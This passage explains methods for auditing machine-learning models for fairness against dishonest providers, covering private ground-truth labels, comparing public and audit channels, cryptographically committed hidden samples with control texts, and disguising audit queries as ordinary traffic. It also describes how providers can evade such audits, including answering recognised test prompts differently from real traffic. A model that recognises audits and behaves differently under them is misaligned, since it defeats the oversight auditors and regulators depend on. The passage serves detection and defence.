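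Altering answers to make a model look fair usually makes it less accurate. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) therefore suggest in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* that the auditor compare the answers with ground-truth labels and suspect manipulation if the model makes too many mistakes. The paper also proves that a provider who knows what the auditor will check against can always find answers that look both fair and honest, so the labels have to be private. CivilComments and Bias in Bios are public, which makes them unsuitable for this check.

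Even with private labels, a provider could hide a gap of 10 to 20 points in experiments with employment records and photographs of celebrities. Increasing the sample to as many as 5,000 queries removed the problem only for the easiest task, recognising whether someone was smiling. On harder tasks, models make many mistakes even when the provider is honest, so altered answers don't stand out. Toxicity would probably be a hard task too, because people disagree about the labels.

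#### Comparing two channels

Another check is to send texts through the public service as well as the provider's audit interface. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023, since updated) proves that an auditor who uses only the audit interface can't detect this kind of deception, however many queries they make. It cites the 2024 European elections, when researchers found that TikTok's data interface didn't match what users saw.

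The two channels may differ for reasons other than deception, so the auditor tests whether there are more mismatches than expected. The expected number must come from an independent source, because the provider could set it high enough to hide the deception. In a simulation with a simple model that predicts income, checking 127 of 750 queries gave a 70% chance of detecting the deception, and checking about 340 made detection almost certain. The simulated provider was hiding a very large disparity, and deception that hid a smaller one would be harder to detect.

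#### Hiding which answers count

Godinot and colleagues propose a protocol that a regulator could impose. The provider answers every text in a large agreed set and sends a cryptographic digest that stops it from changing the answers later. The auditor then retrieves a random part of the answers by a method that hides which ones they looked up. Among these are a few control texts for which the auditor already knows the model's real answer. With k control texts that the provider can't recognise, the chance of catching an altered answer is

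1 − (1 − share of answers altered)^k

With ten control texts, this is 18% if the provider alters 2% of the answers and 34% if it alters 4%.

Godinot and colleagues calculate that hiding the sample often roughly doubles the chance of detection, which is probably too optimistic. A provider must alter a larger share of answers when the sample is hidden, but only because it needs a safety margin in case of an unlucky draw. For gender in COMPAS, a dataset of US criminal-risk records, their inequality gives a margin of about 15 points for an 80% chance of passing, while ordinary sampling error implies about 2. The method also does little for small groups. In a hate speech dataset where the smaller group made up 8% of the texts, detection remained very unlikely even with 50 control texts.

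#### Queries that look like ordinary traffic

An auditor who can't impose a protocol can try to avoid recognition by sending realistic, unpublished texts from ordinary accounts at the pace of a normal user. A provider would easily spot thousands of comments from a public benchmark sent in one afternoon. The three studies of dishonest providers rely on simulations or calculations, so they don't show how often a real company would recognise a disguised audit.

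Repeating the same control queries makes an audit harder to disguise. Chauvin and colleagues point out in their study of log probabilities that a provider could learn to recognise a fixed prompt and keep answering it in the same way. An auditor can therefore keep one fixed control set and draw another at random each time from a large private collection. If the gap changes on the new texts by more than chance would explain but stays the same on the fixed ones, the auditor should resend the fixed texts from a different account with slightly changed wording.
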